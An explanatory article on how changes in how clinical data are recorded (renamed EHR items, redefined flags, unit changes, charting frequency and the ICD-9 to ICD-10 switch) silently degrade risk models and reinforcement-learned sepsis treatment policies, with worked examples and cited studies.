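# How silent changes in recorded inputs degrade learned policies

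## What it means for a record to change while the world does not

Hospitals, websites and companies base many decisions on machine-learning models, which work from records. A hospital model that estimates a patient's risk of dying uses only the diagnosis codes, laboratory results and vital signs in a database. The way people and software produce those records can change while the patients stay the same. For example, intensive care units at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston filed heart rate under item number 211 until 2008, when the hospital replaced its record software, and under item number 220045 afterwards. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, report that the switch gave every clinical measurement a new name, so none of the item numbers used to build a model on the old records would appear in the new ones.

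### The basic terms

The recording process is all the measuring, coding, typing, storing and extracting that turns a state of the world into the value a model receives. For a heart rate, it runs from the sensor on the skin, through the nurse who confirms the reading, to the query that extracts the number from the electronic health record (EHR), the software and database in which a hospital records care. The time given for a reading also depends on this process. The documentation of MIMIC, the public research database drawn from the Boston hospital's records, lists two times for each charted observation: when staff made it, and when they typed it in or validated it. A recording change is a change in this process that alters what a recorded value means, whether or not the world has also changed.

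A model's inputs are called features, and its label is the recorded outcome it learns to predict, such as death in hospital. A learned policy is a rule, fitted to past data, that turns inputs into actions. A hospital follows one when it pages a nurse each time a model's risk score passes a threshold. An AI agent (a language model that calls software tools) also follows one when it picks which tool to call.

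Researchers mostly judge risk models by two measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which outcomes occur. When a well-calibrated model predicts a 10% risk, about one in ten of those patients has the outcome. A model's calibration can worsen without any change in its AUROC. If a recording change doubled every predicted risk, the ranking of patients would stay the same, but an alert set to fire at 10% would start to fire for patients whose real risk is 5%.

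Missingness is the pattern of which values are absent from a record. In the Boston data that Nestor and colleagues used, more than 90% of the hourly laboratory and vital-sign values were missing, because staff order most tests only now and then. Many models use these gaps as a signal, since clinicians test the patients who worry them. The signal transfers poorly between hospitals because gaps depend on local habit, whereas a low blood pressure means much the same anywhere. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models on 7,762 patients from the Boston hospital, with and without features for the timing and frequency of measurements. The extra features raised AUROC from 0.870 to 0.876 on later patients at the same hospital, but did not improve it on 43,878 patients from 204 hospitals in another database, where it went from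 0.819 to 0.818.

### Three kinds of dataset shift

X denotes a model's input features and Y the outcome. P(X) is the distribution of the features, P(Y) is how common each outcome is, and P(Y|X), which a risk model estimates, is the probability of an outcome given the features. Dataset shift means that the joint distribution P(X, Y) differs between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. The term comes from *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), a collection of papers. The usual definitions of its kinds come from *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), by Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, who had found that the terminology was inconsistent. One definition of covariate shift in their survey requires P(Y|X) to change, while others require it to stay the same.

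The joint distribution P(X, Y) factors as either P(Y|X)P(X) or P(X|Y)P(Y). Each standard kind of shift changes one factor in one of these products and holds the other fixed.

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. A model built on younger patients meets older ones, but a patient with given features runs the same risk as before.
- Prior probability shift, or label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. A disease becomes more common and looks the same in the people who have it.
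- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes, so the same input implies a different risk. A better treatment can do this. In the strict version P(X) stays the same.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "covariate shift" only for problems in which the inputs cause the outcome, and "prior probability shift" only for problems in which the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes its symptoms. In the second kind of problem, their concept shift is a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) fixed. They set aside cases in which both factors change at once, which they considered rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. But Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) write in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that such joint shifts are more common than not in healthcare.

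Recording changes are one reason to agree with Butler and colleagues. Amos Storkey described the mechanism, which he called "domain shift", in the opening chapter of the 2009 collection. Suppose a patient has a true state x₀, such as blood glucose concentration, that nobody observes directly. The record holds x = f(x₀), where f is the whole process of measuring and describing that state. The outcome Y depends on x₀, and P(Y|x₀) never changes. Now suppose a new process g replaces f, and assume for simplicity that both are invertible. A recorded value x used to come from patients in state f⁻¹(x), but now comes from patients in state g⁻¹(x). P(Y|X) has therefore changed even though no patient's risk has. P(X) has usually changed too, because the same states are now recorded as different values.

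After a change of units, the same recorded value can describe very different patients. A glucose value of 20 is dangerously high in millimoles per litre and dangerously low in milligrams per decilitre. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) classifies a change of laboratory units as covariate shift, but such a change alters P(Y|X) as well as P(X). A correction that assumes a stable P(Y|X) would continue to interpret a value of 20 as if it were in the old units.

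Some recording changes amount only to covariate shift. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a regional healthcare provider whose records marked 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. Between 75.7% and 90.3% of all adults in the region had received a dose, many of them presumably at pharmacies or stadiums that did not inform the hospital. If the tested adults were vaccinated at the regional rate, more than half of those without the mark were vaccinated. Adding a question about vaccination to the intake form would quickly raise the marked share and change what the absence of a mark means.

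The kind of shift depends on whether the record distinguishes "unknown" from "no". Zhou and colleagues prove that if it does, the change is an ordinary covariate shift, provided that the gaps arise at random or depend only on features that are always recorded. If the record uses zero for both, the change is neither a covariate shift nor a label shift.

When a recording change affects the label, P(Y) changes. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Payment rules that reimbursed sepsis differently from other causes of death led to a measurable rise in documented sepsis. This would be a pure label shift only if the additional cases resembled the earlier ones, and cases labeled as sepsis because of a payment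 rule may well be milder.

The statistical form of a shift therefore does not reveal its cause. Butler and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently there and reweight the data, a standard remedy for covariate shift, but this helps little. The two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which produces different data from the same patient, so the measurements themselves needed to be corrected.

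The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the code system for diagnoses, grew from 13,000 codes in its ninth revision to about 68,000 in its tenth. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro (2025) found that the years before and after the switch formed two separate clusters in a Boston hospital's data, with signs of both covariate shift and concept shift.

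### Seven things that can happen to a recorded value

One recording change can appear as several kinds of shift, so asking what happened to the recorded value is often more useful than classifying the shift.

| Change to the value | Example |
|---|---|
| Renamed | Heart rate moves from item 211 to item 220045. |
| Split or merged | The 13,000 codes of ICD-9 give way to the 68,000 of ICD-10. |
| Redefined | A more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, changes what a "detectable" level implies, as Finlayson and colleagues note. |
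| Rescaled | A laboratory starts to report glucose in millimoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre. |
| Recorded at a different time | A hospital moves a blood test to an earlier point in its standard set of admission orders. |
| No longer recorded, or filled by a default | The old Boston software had a column for whether a measurement was manual or automatic; in MIMIC the column is empty for the new software. |
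| Recorded for different people | A clinic that used to note only the vaccinations it gave begins to ask every patient. |

These changes differ in how much information they lose. Renaming loses none if someone keeps a list matching the new names to the old ones. A split is nearly as harmless, because an analyst can recombine the parts. Nestor and colleagues did this with glucose, which the new Boston software filed under separate items for finger-stick, serum and whole-blood tests. A merger is worse because nobody can recover the parts from the merged value alone.

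One event can also belong to more than one row. A model that looks for item 211 gets a blank once heart rate is renamed. Before 2008, a blank meant that nobody had charted a heart rate in that hour, which may carry information about the patient. Afterwards, it meant only that the heart rate was recorded under a different item.

The last row of the table is the easiest to overlook because every value can be correct. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) uses the term selective measurement for cases where the decision to record a predictor depends on the patient's characteristics or disease. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025), Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues found an example in the Boston data. Among intensive care patients who went on to do well, those admitted at a weekend received fewer distinct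 laboratory tests in their first 24 hours than similar patients admitted on a weekday. Potassium results from a Sunday are as accurate as those from a Tuesday, but they come from a different selection of patients. Jeanselme and colleagues show that such a change alters both P(X) and P(Y|X) in the observed data even when the patients and their outcomes are the same.

### Recording changes and real changes

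We can distinguish a change in recording from a change in the world by imagining the same patient recorded at the same moment by both the old process and the new one. If the two records would differ, the recording process has changed. If they would match but the data still look different, then the patients, their illnesses or their treatment have changed.

Butler and colleagues describe a well-known recording change in oncology, the "Will Rogers" phenomenon, in which a more sensitive diagnostic tool moves patients from one disease stage to another with no change in their health. Finlayson and colleagues, by contrast, give an example of a real change in who the patients are, in which people with few or no symptoms come forward for evaluation after a celebrity's diagnosis becomes public. Clinicians can cause either kind of change. Ordering a test for fewer patients changes the recording process,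 while prescribing a different drug changes what will happen to the patients.

A record and the world it describes often change together. COVID-19 was a new disease, and it also had no ICD-10 code until April 2020, so hospitals recorded early cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. Danish registries recorded a 400% rise in autism prevalence between 1995 and 2010. According to the review *Diagnostic inflation in autism spectrum disorder*, Hansen and colleagues attributed about 60% of that increase to changes in reporting practices alone. The rest may not be biological either, since stigma fell and clinicians became better at finding cases in groups they had neglected.

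In the Boston heart rate data, the patients may have changed when recording moved from item 211 in the old software to item 220045 in the new. MIT's *Deep dive into clinical data* (2020), a set of course slides, gives the average recorded heart rate as 108.9 beats per minute under the old software and 87.4 under the new. The slides offer age as a possible explanation, which is plausible because newborns' hearts beat much faster than adults'. The old values were also spread almost twice as widely, as they would be if they came from a mixture of very different patients.

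### What makes a change silent

A recording change is silent when no error appears and no one responsible for the model learns of it. Automatic checks mostly test form, such as whether a numeric field holds a number, so a glucose of 20 passes in either unit. A new blank also passes in data where more than nine in ten values are already blank. Many models fill in missing values before they compute anything else. Nestor and colleagues used a common method, carrying the last known value forward, so their model always had complete inputs and returned a score. This can cause a silent failure, in which every step runs without an error but the output is wrong.

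The human side has more to do with how hospitals divide their work. A laboratory buys a better test, or an IT department installs a routine update, for reasons unrelated to any model. Finlayson and colleagues warn that such updates can inadvertently change the definitions of a model's predictors. They want IT departments to flag every institution-wide change upstream of a predictive model, and clinicians to flag new templates that IT may miss. Simpler tools have the same weakness. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists software releases and changes in workflow or policy among the causes of faulty hospital alerts. Clinicians override these alerts, which is at least a sign that something is wrong, though the people who maintain the alerts may not see it.

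A change can be silent in this sense even when everyone knows about it. In 2008 every nurse in the Boston units knew the software was new, but a model that still read item 211 would have received blanks and kept returning scores unless someone had the job of matching the old item numbers to the new ones.

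## Why a policy fails when its inputs change meaning

A model fitted to old records learns the risk associated with each recorded value at the time. If recording practices later change so that the same value applies to a different group of patients, the model still returns the old risk.

Write Storkey's x = f(x₀) as X = m(Z), with Z for the patient's true state and m for the recording process. Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, use the same form and let m vary with the environment, for example with the scanner a hospital owns. As in Storkey's account, a patient's chance of the outcome, r(Z), depends only on the true state. A model trained under m then estimates

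E[Y | X = x] = the average of r(Z) over all patients with m(Z) = x.

In practice m is rarely invertible, since one diagnosis code covers patients in many conditions. The right answer for x is therefore an average over a group, and it changes when a new process m′ assigns x to a different group. More training data from the old period would not help, because it would only estimate the old average more precisely.

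### A flag that changes its meaning

Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a flag for hypertension. Of these, 30 later have a serious event, as do 18 of the other 900 patients. A model with the flag as its only input learns a risk of 30% for flagged patients and 2% for the rest. The hospital's policy is to treat everyone with the flag.

Now the definition of the flag changes. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) point out in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* that "hypertension" can mean either a blood pressure of at least 140/90 in someone who takes no drugs for it, or the use of such drugs. Two definitions like these could flag equal numbers of quite different people. Suppose the new definition still flags 100 patients, but only 12 of them have the event, and so do 36 of the unflagged patients.

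| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 100 | 100 |
| Events among the flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Events among the unflagged | 18 | 36 |
| Actual risk with the flag | 30% | 12% |
| Actual risk without the flag | 2% | 4% |
| Share of patients with the event who have the flag | 62.5% | 25.0% |
| Share of patients without the event who lack the flag | 92.6% | 90.8% |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.58 |

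With a single yes-or-no input, AUROC is the average of the two shares above it. The policy still treats 100 patients but now reaches 12 events instead of 30.

The flag is as common as before, so P(X) is unchanged, and no statistical test on the flag alone can detect the change, however many patients it uses. A test on outcomes alone cannot detect it either, because the event rate is 4.8% in both periods. The model's average prediction is also still correct, because it predicts a 30% risk for 10% of patients and a 2% risk for the other 90%, which averages to 4.8%. The only way to detect the change is to match each patient's flag to that patient's outcome, and outcomes can take months to arrive.

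Other features can reveal the change sooner if they are related to the flag. Suppose 300 of the patients are over 75, including 60 of those flagged under the old definition but only 25 of those flagged under the new one. Testing age and the flag separately would show no change, but testing them together would show that fewer flagged patients were over 75. This works only if the patients who lost the flag differ from those who gained it in some recorded feature, and if that feature is still recorded the same way. If the two groups are alike in every other recorded feature, the change can be detected only from outcomes.

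The old model now also has a worse Brier score than a prediction of 4.8% for every patient. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none). The model's score rises from 0.039 to 0.049, while the constant prediction would score 0.046. Refitting the model would correct the two risks to 12% and 4%, but AUROC would stay at 0.58. Eastwood and colleagues reserve the term "measurement shift" for changes where recovering the original features is enough to restore performance. This includes a change of units but not the redefined flag, because the new flag doesn't indicate who would have had the old one.

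### Codes that vanish and codes that spread

A code that disappears causes a different problem. If the hospital stops recording the flag, all 1,000 patients look unflagged and the model gives each of them a 2% risk. It then predicts 20 events when 48 will occur, its AUROC falls to 0.5, and the policy treats nobody.

Suppose instead that a new billing rule leads coders to add the flag to 200 more patients, only 6 of whom have the event. The flagged group now has 300 patients and 36 events, an actual risk of 12%, but the model still assigns them a 30% risk and predicts 104 events across all patients. AUROC falls only to 0.74 because flagged patients are still at higher risk than the others. The policy treats three times as many people but reaches only 6 more who have the event. It misses patients when a code vanishes and treats patients unnecessarily when one spreads, and a hospital that watched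 only AUROC might barely notice the second problem. Both changes alter how often the flag appears, which makes them easier to detect than a redefinition.

Cancer registries provide a real case of vanishing codes. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, trained models of five-year survival on successive years of US registry data. For lung cancer, the registries introduced a set of codes for the extent of disease in 1983, replaced it in 1988 and dropped the replacement in 2003. AUROC jumped when each set was introduced, and models that depended on a set lost accuracy when it disappeared. Models trained on all past years held up better in 2003 than those trained on only the latest four, possibly because they had also learned to predict without the codes.

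The harm from a missing feature depends on how it relates to the other features. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton prove that missing features can make a linear model's error any number of times larger than the error from guessing the average. Their construction uses two features that offset each other. For example, let Y = 3X₁ + X₂ plus noise, and let X₂ = −3X₁ plus noise, where X₁ and both noise terms have variance 1. The X₁ parts cancel, so Y has a variance of only 2. If the record starts storing zero in place of X₁, the model's prediction is just X₂, and nothing cancels the −3X₁ in it. The mean squared error is then 10, five times that of guessing the average.

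### False signals from gaps and carried-forward values

For each measurement in each hour, Nestor and colleagues gave their models the carried-forward value, a flag for whether anyone had taken the measurement that hour, and the time since it was last taken. With 181 measurements, this made 543 inputs an hour. Two-thirds of them described when staff had charted something, so any change in charting habits alters them directly.

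A hospital ward might switch from charting blood pressure every hour to every four hours. Suppose a patient's systolic pressure is 120 at eight o'clock and falls to 85 at ten, but the fall isn't charted until noon. The model would have received the lower reading at ten under hourly charting, but now it still receives the eight o'clock reading of 120 at nine, ten and eleven, so the patient looks stable. The time since the last reading, which is also an input, can add a second error. If nurses used to skip readings only for patients who seemed well, the model will have learned that a three-hour gap means low risk, and it will now lower the risk score of everyone on the ward.

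More frequent charting can make a model overestimate patients' risk. Nestor and colleagues mention a blood-pressure item in the Boston data that staff suddenly began to record more often in 2004. In earlier years, staff may have taken frequent readings from the patients who worried them, so a model trained on those years could associate the extra readings with danger.

Filling in missing values with statistical estimates does not avoid the problem. The usual method estimates a missing test result from patients who had the test. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* considers lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation that intensive care staff measure when they suspect shock or sepsis. Whether the estimates are reliable depends on why staff order the test. If they decide based only on features already in the model, such as blood pressure, patients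 with the same features have the same risk whether or not they were tested, and the estimates are sound. But if staff respond to something the model lacks, such as how the patient looks, the tested patients are sicker than their features suggest, and the estimates make untested patients look sicker than they are. The paper proves that, among all patients with given features, the resulting average error in predicted risk equals the difference between the tested patients' risk and the whole group's risk.

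A new ordering rule could move a hospital from one situation to the other. If every patient with low blood pressure automatically got a lactate test, the presence of a result would no longer reflect a clinician's suspicion.

### When the label is redefined

The recording process also produces the label. Suppose the flag keeps its meaning but the hospital broadens its definition of the event, so staff record 40 additional mild cases, 4 among flagged patients and 36 among the rest. Measured AUROC falls from 0.78 to 0.66. The policy still treats the same 100 patients and reaches the same 30 serious events, so its decisions are as good as before. An analyst who saw only the AUROC might replace a working model.

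Every figure computed from the record can also look normal while the policy fails. Suppose the redefined flag again has 12 real events among flagged patients and 36 among the rest, but the same billing rule now shapes both the flag and the outcome code. Coders record the event for 30 flagged patients, 18 of whom did not have it, and for only 18 of the 36 unflagged patients who did. The recorded totals match the original 30 and 18, and AUROC is again 0.78, but the policy reaches only 12 of the 48 real events. Such an exact match is contrived, but this kind of masking can happen whenever one change in coding affects both features and labels.

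A label can also be wrong for its purpose from the start. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) cites an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a model that used the cost of medical care as a stand-in for medical need. Such a model can predict cost accurately and still direct help to the wrong people. If prices or billing rules changed, its labels would change even if no one's need had changed. Correcting for such errors is difficult because an analyst must choose a model of how the recorded outcome relates to the real one and then estimate its parameters.

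### Whether flexible models suffer more

Flexible models, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, can use combinations of features that a simple regression ignores. This could make them more dependent on quirks of recording. In 2015, Jung and Shah tested a related idea by predicting delayed healing from records of about 150,000 wounds. Elaborate combinations of models beat the best simple model when patients were split randomly between training and test sets, but this advantage disappeared when the models were trained on earlier records and tested on later ones. The test did not separate the effects of new recording habits from those of new patients or treatments, so the result can't be attributed specifically to changes in recording.

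Zhou, Chen and Lipton compared logistic regression with boosted decision trees and a neural network on seven prediction tasks. In three of them, colon cancer survival, lung cancer survival and death from COVID-19, the trees and the neural network started ahead, but logistic regression later overtook both. This happened after about four years for the two cancers and seven months for COVID-19. But the boosted trees stayed ahead throughout for breast cancer and for patients awaiting a liver transplant. In a newer version of the Boston intensive care data, logistic regression was best from the beginning.

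Studies of calibration also disagree. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a Vanderbilt study, concluded that regression models need more frequent updating than machine-learning models. Among its mortality models, random forests, neural networks and a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients were less sensitive to changes in the mix of patients. The penalized regression's result suggests that model complexity is not the only factor. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes a readmission study with the opposite pattern. On later patients, the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too moderate, stayed near 1 for logistic regression but fell to between 0.88 and 0.93 for the tree-based models.

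Part of the disagreement may come from mixing different kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, a model that has captured P(Y|X) correctly remains correct, and a flexible model has a better chance of capturing it. After a change in m, even a perfect estimate of the old relation can be wrong. In the flag example, flexibility makes no difference because any well-fitted model would learn 30% and 2%, and all would fail equally. Flexibility matters more when there are many inputs, because a flexible model may then rely on charting patterns that a simpler one would have missed.

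### What a policy adds to a prediction

A slightly wrong prediction may do no harm until someone acts on it. Most clinical policies act when a score passes a fixed threshold, so a small shift in the scores can change the decision for many patients at once.

Luijken and colleagues describe a new measurement as ψ + θ × the old one, plus random error. For example, a replacement glucose monitor with a different calibration might add a constant ψ to every reading. Suppose a model predicts an outcome from glucose alone, each unit raises the log-odds by 0.05, and the new monitor reads 10 units too high. Every patient's predicted odds rise by a factor of about 1.65. AUROC stays the same, but a patient whose risk is 6.3% now scores 10%, which triggers an alert if the threshold is 10%. The number of extra alerts depends on how many patients have risks between 6.3% and 10%, and there may be many where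 serious outcomes are rare.

A model's risk scores can drift far from actual outcomes. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports how EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, performed over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, its average predicted risk was 5.6% and actual mortality was 4.1%. By 2011, the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, while actual mortality had fallen to 2.8%. Better surgery may explain some of the gap, so this is not clean evidence of a recording change. Whatever the cause, a rule that reserved extra care for patients above a fixed score would probably have selected more of them as mortality fell.

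*Validation is not enough* followed several clinical AI systems after deployment and found that calibration worsened first, while AUROC stayed acceptable for long periods. The decline was associated more with rising numbers of missing inputs, data delays and changes in which features were available than with changes in the patients. This is what one would expect if recording changes were a major cause, but an association cannot establish that they were.

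A policy's actions also affect what is later recorded. An alert may prompt a nurse to repeat a blood test, and a model with timing inputs then receives a recent measurement, which it may have learned to treat as a sign of danger. Its next score then rises even if the patient's condition has not changed. Luijken and colleagues describe a slower change, in which doctors who know that a model uses body weight may start to weigh the patients they are worried about, although the model was built on self-reported weights. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* warns that using T-MACS, a diagnostic model for emergency departments, can change the associations between predictors and outcomes that the model relies on. Treatment that follows an alert can also prevent the predicted event, which makes it harder to check the model against outcomes later.

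### Treatment policies learned from records

Some researchers use reinforcement learning to find the treatment rule, or policy. An algorithm searches for the policy that earns the most reward, such as survival, over a series of decisions. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) describes a version in which the policy's input is the patient's history. The algorithm has only the recorded history, so what it learns can depend on how someone processed the records.

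Much of this work concerns sepsis, where clinicians choose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Researchers usually divide each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and summarise the measurements and treatments in each. A four-hour block can hide a fall in blood pressure, the drug given in response and the recovery. Even a one-hour block can mix measurements from before and after a treatment. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (Lu, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by ending a block at the moment of treatment and moving later measurements into the next one.

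Lu and colleagues then varied how they processed the data for 7,956 sepsis patients from the Boston hospital and compared the treatments that the learned policies recommended. Grouping the data into four-hour instead of one-hour blocks made the policy recommend vasopressors 40% more often and fluid alone 34% less often, although the patients and the care they had received were the same. With a different type of neural network summarising each patient's history, the longer blocks instead made the policy recommend the maximum fluid dose more than twice as often. Leaving past treatments out of the history made the policy recommend a vasopressor at every time point. Lu and colleagues suggest that without this information the algorithm could not account for the cumulative harm of too much treatment.

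These figures probably overstate the effect of the processing alone. Lu and colleagues also retrained the same policy from different random starting points and got noticeably different vasopressor recommendations each time, though the estimated benefits were similar. Some of the 40% may therefore come from chance variation in training.

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) reports a more controlled comparison, using records of 18,377 intensive care stays divided into blocks of one, two, four or eight hours. Each policy was also tested on block lengths other than the one it had learned on, which resembles a change in the data pipeline after deployment. Scores run from 0 for death to 100 for survival, and the clinicians' own decisions scored 94.1. With the more stable of two training methods, a policy learned on eight-hour blocks scored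 94.1 on eight-hour records and 93.3 on one-hour records. On four-hour records, policies learned on one-, two- and four-hour blocks all scored about 94.9.

These differences are small and within the margins of error, so the experiment does not show that a mismatch in block length would cause more deaths. But the scores are estimated from past records and are weak evidence of how a policy would perform on patients. Policies that prescribe very different drugs can also have similar scores, as Lu and colleagues' repeated training runs showed.

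## The change from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes

A diagnosis code records a clinician's judgement as a short string that a computer can count. In ICD-9, for example, 576.2 means an obstructed bile duct. US insurers use the codes to decide what to pay, and health agencies use them to track diseases. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) also lists quality assessment, research and risk adjustment, which directs more money to health plans with sicker members. Risk models use the codes as features because the codes summarise a patient's medical history, and researchers often use them as labels.

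In most clinical record systems, according to *Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording*, the clinician types some text to record a diagnosis and picks from a list of options the software returns. Two hospitals whose software offers different lists could therefore record different codes for the same patient.

### What changed on 1 October 2015

On 1 October 2015, US healthcare providers had to switch from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM, the American clinical versions of ICD-9 and ICD-10. Ellis and colleagues studied insurance claims for an average of 22 million people a month and found that 99.8% of the diagnoses from that October carried the new codes. Since the population's health did not change overnight, a sudden jump in recorded cases of a disease on that date almost certainly comes from the change in how diagnoses were recorded.

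ICD-9 had about 13,000 codes and ICD-10 has about 68,000. Much of the growth comes from details such as which side of the body is affected or whether a visit is the first for an injury. Gout went from 15 codes to more than 300, according to Woodworth, Panozzo and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Selected Cardiovascular-Related Events*.

The new system also dropped some details. ICD-9 had seven codes for one kind of primary tuberculous infection, depending on how the laboratory had confirmed it, but ICD-10 has only one, A15.7. For other conditions, ICD-10 records about the same amount of detail but of a different kind. For spotting in pregnancy, ICD-9 recorded whether the woman had delivered during that episode of care, while ICD-10 records the trimester, and neither can be worked out from the other.

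### How the mapping tables work

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published two tables, the General Equivalence Mappings (GEMs), for translating between the two code sets. The forward table lists every ICD-9 code with its plausible ICD-10 translations, and the backward table does the reverse. CDC's user's guide, *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018), describes each row as a source code, a target code and five digits. The first digit is 1 if the match is only approximate, the second is 1 if there is no match, and the third is 1 if several target codes must be combined to express the source code. The last two digits show which codes to combine.

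The ICD-9 code 599.72, for microscopic hematuria (blood in the urine that is visible only under a microscope), splits into three:

| ICD-9 code | ICD-10 code | Meaning of the ICD-10 code | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 599.72 | R31.1 | Benign essential microscopic hematuria | 10000 |
| 599.72 | R31.21 | Asymptomatic microscopic hematuria | 10000 |
| 599.72 | R31.29 | Other microscopic hematuria | 10000 |

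Someone with the patient's chart can choose the right row, but the old code alone isn't enough to choose it. Translating from new codes to old is easier because all three new codes map to 599.72, so a model trained on the old code loses nothing.

The ICD-9 code V64.41, which recorded that surgeons had begun a keyhole operation and converted it to open surgery, had no ICD-10 equivalent at first. The US health department's *General Equivalence Mappings Documentation for Technical Users* gives its forward entry, from ICD-9 to ICD-10, as "NoDx" with the digits 11000. ICD-10 later gained a code with the same meaning, Z53.31, but until then a model that had learned to treat V64.41 as a sign of a difficult operation would have lost that signal. ICD-10 also has codes for underdosing, when a patient takes less of a drug than prescribed, that match nothing in ICD-9, so a model built on older records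 could not have learned what they imply.

Some ICD-10 codes combine several ICD-9 codes. For example, R65.21 (severe sepsis with septic shock) combines 995.92 (severe sepsis) and 785.52 (septic shock). For an equally sick patient, a model that counts diagnosis codes would count two before the switch and one after.

Codes with identical titles can also cover different diseases. Both systems have a code called "Other specified bacterial diseases", but the ICD-10 version includes rhinoscleroma, a chronic infection of the nose, which had its own code in ICD-9. An "other" code covers whatever the neighbouring codes leave out, so adding or removing one of those codes changes its meaning.

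Ellis and colleagues cite an estimate that only 5% of ICD-9 codes map one-to-one to ICD-10, and *Comparing chronic condition rates using ICD-9 and ICD-10 in VA patients FY2014–2016* reports that a third or more have no easily discernible counterpart. CDC's guide warns that "GEMs [General Equivalence Mappings] are not crosswalks" and leaves users to choose among the alternatives according to their purpose.

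### How coders actually used the new codes

The mapping tables show which new codes could replace an old one, but coders may choose differently. Nelson, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Are ICD codes reliable for observational studies?*, compared the tables with actual coding in the US Department of Veterans Affairs health system. They grouped codes into clusters, each containing ICD-9 codes and the ICD-10 codes linked to them, and studied the 687 most used clusters. If coding had followed the tables, each cluster's total use would have continued smoothly through October 2015, whichever of its codes coders picked.

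Nelson and colleagues trained models on the ICD-9 years to predict the use of each cluster of diagnosis codes from inputs such as visits, laboratory tests and prescriptions. These inputs are a useful check because the code change did not redefine them. In many clusters, the actual use of ICD-10 codes differed greatly from the prediction. The team reviewed a random sample of clusters by hand and judged the changes problematic in 66% of them, with no apparent explanation in 37%.

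The pattern also varied widely between the department's sites, which is harder to correct than a uniform change. Each site had its own new recording process (m′ in the notation of the previous section), so no single national table could reverse the changes at every site. National totals could look steady if an increase at one site offset a decrease at another.

*Changes in Coding of Suicide Attempts or Self-Harm* found that recorded self-inflicted injuries and poisonings rose abruptly at the transition from ICD-9 to ICD-10, consistently across health systems. Recorded injuries and poisonings of undetermined intent appeared to fall, but the pattern differed considerably between systems. The paper concludes that these changes were almost certainly artifacts of coding. If such labels were used to train a suicide-risk model, the outcome would have become more common in the training data for no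 clinical reason.

Many models use broader categories instead of individual codes, but some of these categories also jumped at the switch. Ellis and colleagues tested three sets of categories on their insurance claims from 2010 to 2017. None of the 19 broad World Health Organization (WHO) chapters jumped by 20% or more, but 20 of the 127 categories that the US health department used to adjust payments did, as did 46 of the 282 in a set widely used for research and quality measurement.

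In the payment categories, recorded heart attacks rose by 131.5% with the switch to ICD-10. The department had started to count a common type that lacks a particular sign on the electrocardiogram. The research categories already included this type and showed no meaningful change. Diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92.4% in the payment categories, mostly because ICD-10 has single codes that link diabetes to another condition. For example, the combined code for diabetes and low blood sugar counted a patient as having a complication, which separate ICD-9 codes for the two conditions did not necessarily do.

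A new revision does not always cause this much disruption. *Implementation of ICD-10 in Canada* found that Canada's earlier switch did not substantially change the coding of common conditions, although the average number of diagnoses per hospital visit varied between provinces.

### Five health outcomes in 13 databases

The Sentinel System, which the US Food and Drug Administration uses to monitor the safety of medical products, depends on diagnosis codes to find patients with a given outcome. Panozzo, Woodworth and colleagues tested how well this worked across the transition in *Early impact of the ICD-10-CM transition on selected health outcomes* (2018). Using data from January 2010 to December 2016 in 13 databases covering about 172 million health plan members, they measured new cases of heart attack, ischemic stroke and angioedema (swelling under the skin) and the prevalence of diabetes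 and hypertension. For each outcome, they tried four ICD-10 definitions, one from published studies in other countries and three from different ways of using the mapping tables.

Heart attack and hypertension had similar rates before and after the switch. The other three outcomes did not show consistent trends under some or all of the new definitions.

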